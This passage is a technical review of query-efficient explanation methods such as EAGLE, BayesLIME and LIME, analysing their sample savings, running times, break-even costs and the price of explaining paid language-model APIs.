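EAGLE's more informative queries explain part of its stability advantage over BayesLIME. On Adult, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times BayesLIME's. After subtracting the prior's share, EAGLE's queries provided about 1.7 times as much information, which should reduce sampling error by 23%. One minus the Jaccard similarity was 45% lower, at 0.178 for EAGLE and 0.326 for BayesLIME. When errors are small, the chance that two features swap places is roughly proportional to the error, so better information explains perhaps half of the improvement.

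The rest may come from EAGLE choosing more similar queries in each run. It favours points at one distance from the instance and always takes the top ten candidates, so the surrogate's misfit is similar every time. In the extreme case of the cubic black box, querying only the endpoints gives the same slope in every run but a less accurate line than a hundred uniform draws, whose slope varies with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

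## How many queries and how much time does active sampling save?

Slack and colleagues derived a formula, *perturbations-to-go*, that predicts how many more queries an explanation needs. The user first runs S seed perturbations, then chooses a confidence level and a width W for the credible intervals. The number of further queries is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/q)²) − S

where s² is the misfit estimated from the seeds, π̄ is the seeds' average weight, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

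The formula assumes random masks in which each feature is on half the time. After N queries, the diagonal entries of ZᵀWZ are then about π̄N/2 and the off-diagonal entries about π̄N/4. Inverting this matrix gives each coefficient a variance of about 4s²/(π̄N). Setting the standard deviation equal to W/q and solving for N gives the total number of queries. The formula then subtracts the number of seeds from this total.

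Suppose 200 seeds give s² = 0.1 and an average weight of 0.5. For W = 0.1, the total is 307 queries, so the explainer needs about 107 more. For W = 0.05, the total is four times as large, so the explainer needs about 1,029 more. For W = 0.2, the total is 77, so the 200 seeds are already more than enough.

Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their derivation it is half the width. A user who wants an interval that spans 0.1 therefore needs to enter 0.05, which in this example raises the number of additional queries from 107 to 1,029.

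In tests on images of the digit 4 and photographs of French bulldogs, the intervals came out close to the requested widths. For the tighter intervals, the estimated number of queries ranged from 200 to 20,000 across images of the digit. A fixed budget of 5,000 queries would be far too large for some of these images and too small for others.

The formula gives the number of queries needed with random masks, which is the baseline for judging an active method. In the ImageNet test, focused sampling needed 300 queries, compared with more than 450 for random masks.

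### EAGLE's savings over BayesLIME

Chugh and colleagues ran BayesLIME for 500 queries and recorded when EAGLE first matched its result on two measures. One is CCM, the consistency score that combines signs and ranks. The other is D-efficiency, (|V₀| / |V|)^(1/d), where a score of 4 means the variance in a typical direction has fallen to a quarter of its starting value.

| Dataset | EAGLE queries to match D-efficiency | Saving | EAGLE queries to match CCM | Saving |
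|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 390 | 22% | 70 | 86% |
| German Credit | 340 | 32% | 180 | 64% |
| Adult | 310 | 38% | 240 | 52% |
| Magic | 310 | 38% | 110 | 78% |
| MNIST | 380 | 24% | 60 | 88% |
| ImageNet | 390 | 22% | 200 | 60% |

The D-efficiency comparison favours EAGLE by construction, because the candidate with the highest EAGLE score also raises D-efficiency the most. EAGLE is therefore expected to do better, and the useful result is the size of the gap.

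D-efficiency also indicates little about the explanation itself. In the loan example, with the prior precision at 1, perturbations A to D give a D-efficiency of 2.00 and A, C, D and E give 1.97, but the resulting explanations differ on whether income or debt matters more.

The savings measured by CCM are larger but harder to interpret. On COMPAS, one EAGLE query is worth about 1.3 BayesLIME queries by D-efficiency but about seven by CCM. Better information can't account for that difference. Some of it probably comes from EAGLE choosing similar perturbations in every run.

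The way queries are counted may also overstate EAGLE's saving. Chugh and colleagues record the first budget at which EAGLE matches BayesLIME, and a noisy score can reach a target early by luck. EAGLE matched BayesLIME's D-efficiency on every instance, but its CCM on only "the large majority". If the averages leave out the instances on which EAGLE never matched BayesLIME's CCM, they overstate the saving.

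The comparison with random sampling matters more to someone deciding whether to replace LIME. Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE's D-efficiency at 500 queries was about 1.5 times that of both BayesLIME, which uses focused sampling, and BayLIME, which samples perturbations at random. Focused sampling therefore seems to have yielded little more information than random sampling in this test, so savings of 22% to 38% are a reasonable guess for EAGLE against LIME too.

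#### Does a stronger prior raise D-efficiency?

Chugh and colleagues also report that D-efficiency rises steadily with the precision of the prior, λ, on all four tabular datasets. For a fixed set of perturbations, their formula implies the opposite. The starting covariance is I/λ and the final one is (λI + ZᵀWZ)⁻¹, so the ratio of determinants is

|V₀| / |V| = |I + ZᵀWZ/λ|

D-efficiency falls as the prior precision λ grows, because a stronger prior leaves less uncertainty for the queries to remove. If the queries explore all directions equally and D-efficiency is 10 at the default λ, it should be 1.9 when λ is ten times larger and 91 when λ is ten times smaller.

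The small changes in EAGLE's choices as λ varies can't explain a steady rise. For every possible set of perturbations, the ratio is lower at a higher λ, so the best achievable ratio is lower too. The code for this test may have kept V₀ fixed while λ changed, which would make the measure rise with λ even if the explainer made no queries. The main results don't seem to have this problem. With V₀ fixed at I and λ = 20, D-efficiency on MNIST would be at least 20, but the reported value for BayesLIME is 3.1.

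### Running time

Fewer queries don't necessarily mean a faster explanation. Chugh and colleagues timed the methods on COMPAS, where the black box is a random forest on the same computer. The table gives seconds per explanation.

| Method | 50 queries | 100 queries | 200 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| EAGLE | 0.651 | 1.386 | 3.195 | 8.160 |
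| BayesLIME | 1.047 | 2.520 | 5.189 | 14.562 |
| UnRAvEL | 68.4 | 73.0 | 85.3 | 102.3 |

At 500 queries, EAGLE took 72 times as long as LIME, and UnRAvEL took about 900 times as long as LIME. EAGLE took 44% less time than BayesLIME and was also faster on the other five datasets. On ImageNet, EAGLE took 7.1 seconds and BayesLIME took 34.7 seconds.

Chugh and colleagues, in their plain-language account, attribute EAGLE's speed to its closed-form score, which avoids the optimisation loops of other Bayesian methods. That may explain the speed gap between EAGLE and UnRAvEL. But BayesLIME's score also has a closed form and requires nearly the same arithmetic, so the speed gap between EAGLE and BayesLIME more likely comes from differences in their code.

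EAGLE's time is nearly proportional to its number of rounds. It starts with 10 seeds and then queries 10 perturbations per round, so budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 take 4, 9, 19 and 49 rounds. The times work out to between 0.15 and 0.17 seconds per round at all four budgets.

The acquisition rule needs very little of that time. Scoring 1,000 candidates with ten features takes about 110,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can do in under a millisecond. On MNIST, with 20 super-pixels, a whole explanation took 0.69 seconds, or 14 milliseconds per round including the queries. So the tabular times probably reflect how the code generates candidates or calls the forest, and a better implementation could be much faster. A smaller candidate pool might also save time, since D-efficiency and CCM hardly changed when Chugh and colleagues varied the pool size between 100 and 2,000.

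### When does a saved query pay for the selection?

An active method saves time overall if the black box is slow enough. The break-even point is the time per query at which both methods finish together:

break-even time = (extra computing time) / (queries saved)

On COMPAS, suppose 390 EAGLE queries replace 500 random ones. EAGLE would take 6.34 seconds for 390 queries, interpolating between its times for 200 and 500. LIME takes 0.113 seconds for 500. EAGLE therefore takes 6.23 seconds longer but saves 110 queries, so it breaks even when each query takes about 57 milliseconds. The next table repeats the calculation for larger savings, using the COMPAS times throughout.

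| Assumed saving | EAGLE queries | EAGLE's computing time | Break-even time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (D-efficiency on COMPAS) | 390 | 6.34 s | 57 ms |
| 38% (highest by D-efficiency) | 310 | 5.02 s | 26 ms |
| 86% (CCM on COMPAS) | 70 | 0.95 s | 1.9 ms |

The forest is far below all three. LIME's time rises by 0.057 seconds between 200 and 500 queries, or 0.19 milliseconds per query. In the 8.16 seconds that EAGLE needs for 500 queries, LIME could make about 43,000. If EAGLE's 500 queries are as informative as about 640 random ones, LIME's sampling error with 43,000 queries would be about an eighth of EAGLE's. For a small model on the user's own computer, drawing more random perturbations is much better than active sampling.

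The trade-off is closer for the large image classifier. If selection takes about as long on ImageNet as on MNIST, the network accounts for most of EAGLE's 7.1 seconds there, at roughly 13 milliseconds per query. Making 390 queries instead of 500 would save about 1.4 seconds of network time and add about half a second of selection. Slack and colleagues also found that focused sampling reached a good value of P(ε = 0) faster than random sampling on ImageNet photographs, though that value is only an estimate of the surrogate's fit, computed from the surrogate itself.

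### Forty-nine rounds or one batch

The break-even calculation assumes that the black box processes queries one at a time. LIME can send all 500 at once, whereas EAGLE as published sends its 10 seeds and then runs 49 rounds, waiting for the outputs of each.

Suppose a remote model takes two seconds to respond and can process any number of queries in parallel. LIME then takes two seconds, while EAGLE sends its 390 queries in 39 successive calls, which take 78 seconds, and spends another six on selection. Each extra second of response time adds one second to LIME's total and 39 to EAGLE's. If the model instead handles one query at a time, LIME takes 1,000 seconds and EAGLE about 786.

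LIME finishes before EAGLE once the server can process just 14 queries at a time. At 13, LIME's 500 queries take 39 turns, the same number as EAGLE needs.

EAGLE's scores don't depend on the black box's outputs, so it could avoid the waiting by choosing all 390 perturbations in advance. Focused sampling and UnRAvEL can't, because their choices depend partly on the outputs.

### Large language models as costly black boxes

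The practical case for saving queries is strongest for large language models, which many users can only reach through a paid interface. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that 50 LIME explanations of GPT-4o, with 1,000 queries each, cost more than $100, or about $2 per explanation and $0.002 per query.

At such prices, the computing time for selection hardly matters. If the explainer's own machine costs $1 an hour, EAGLE's extra 6.23 seconds cost $0.0017. EAGLE saves 110 queries, so it breaks even at about $0.000016 per query, and a GPT-4o query costs more than 100 times as much.

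The price of a query can depend on how the explainer sends it, though. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and half that for requests that can wait for batch processing. The table applies these prices to an explanation in which every query has 1,000 input tokens and a 10-token reply.

| How the explainer chooses and sends queries | Queries | Price per query | Total |
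|---|---|---|---|
| Random, immediate replies | 500 | $0.0042 | $2.10 |
| EAGLE in rounds, immediate replies | 390 | $0.0042 | $1.64 |
| Random, one discounted batch | 500 | $0.0021 | $1.05 |
| EAGLE planned in advance, one discounted batch | 390 | $0.0021 | $0.82 |

The batch discount saves more than the acquisition rule does. A method that needs immediate replies is cheaper than random sampling in a batch only if it cuts the number of queries by more than half. OpenAI's *Batch API* guide describes the same 50% discount, with up to 50,000 requests per batch and completion within 24 hours. One batch could hold 100 LIME explanations of 500 queries each. Sending EAGLE's 39 calls as successive batches could take up to 39 days, though batches often finish sooner, according to the guide.

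These figures use the 22% saving measured on tables and images. Chugh and colleagues show one text explanation, for a spam detector, but don't measure savings on text. A language model can also give different replies to the same prompt. This variation is real noise, which the Bayesian surrogate's noise term describes better than it describes the surrogate's lack of fit to a deterministic model. Because of this variation, repeating a query can still give some information.

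Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, took an average of 1,320 seconds to explain one prediction that a fine-tuned language model made about a court case. If nearly all of that time went to running the model one query after another, using 22% fewer queries would save about 290 seconds, far more than the few seconds that selection takes.

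Some studies also use very few queries per feature, which is where the choice of perturbations should help most. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), researchers used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect five language models. They made only 200 queries per question in the main experiment, but the whole study still took about 1,425,000. With 100 features and 200 equally weighted random queries, the formula d/(N − d − 1) puts the surrogate's excess error at about 100%, so its squared error on fresh prompts would be roughly twice that of the best linear fit. (KernelSHAP's weights are not equal, so this is only a rough guide.)

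### Larger savings from other changes

Several other ways of reducing calls to a language model save more than EAGLE's 22% to 38%, although each study uses a different baseline.

Changing the estimator can also reduce the number of queries. For a loan dataset with 21 features, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used a permutation-based version of SHAP that needed about 440 model calls per explanation, roughly a fifth of what KernelSHAP would have needed. SPEX, a method that looks for interactions between features, needs about 20,000 calls for a prompt with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (2025) gets equally faithful explanations with a tenth of the calls by first fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts.

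Liu and colleagues instead run ordinary LIME on a cheaper language model and use the result to explain the expensive one. They first test, on up to 50 inputs from the task, whether the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. They then check for each new input that the two models make the same prediction. This lowered costs by 88% while keeping over 90% of the fidelity. The initial test requires explanations of the expensive model, so the method suits users with many predictions to explain.

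*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once, then uses a small open model to compute how probable the closed model's reply is when parts of the prompt are missing. On 50 questions with 60 perturbations each, the words RoPE-LIME selected matched hand-labelled influential words better than those from gSMILE, which queries the closed model for every perturbation (F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.37). This is weak evidence about how the closed model used the prompt, because the labels reflect which words people consider influential and the perturbations test only the small model.

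A separate explainer model can spread the queries and training time over many explanations. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a small network on a language model's prompts and replies. The network can then estimate which sentences of a new prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the reply, with no further queries. This makes sense for a company that explains thousands of outputs, but much less sense for a person who wants one explanation.

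Most of these savings can be combined with active sampling. For example, a user could run EAGLE on a proxy model that needs less compute per query. But the less compute each query needs, the less there is to gain from choosing queries carefully.

### When one query takes minutes

Active selection looks most attractive when a single evaluation is so slow that the user has time for only a few dozen. In *ShaplEIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) study such cases, including feature importance that requires retraining a model on each subset of features. Their method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and evaluates the subset with the highest expected information gain about the Shapley values. Unlike EAGLE, it learns from the outputs by re-estimating how strongly each feature affects the result after each evaluation. It also removes evaluated subsets from the candidates to prevent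 repeats.

Across problems with 8 to 101 features or other inputs, ShaplEIG estimated Shapley values more accurately than the best existing methods when few evaluations were allowed. If each evaluation requires ten minutes of retraining, even UnRAvEL's 102 seconds of computing would save time overall if it avoided one evaluation.

The adaptive method still takes almost 17 hours to run 100 ten-minute evaluations one after another. A user with 100 machines could evaluate 100 random subsets in ten minutes, so the adaptive method suits someone with limited total computing time more than someone who needs the answer quickly.
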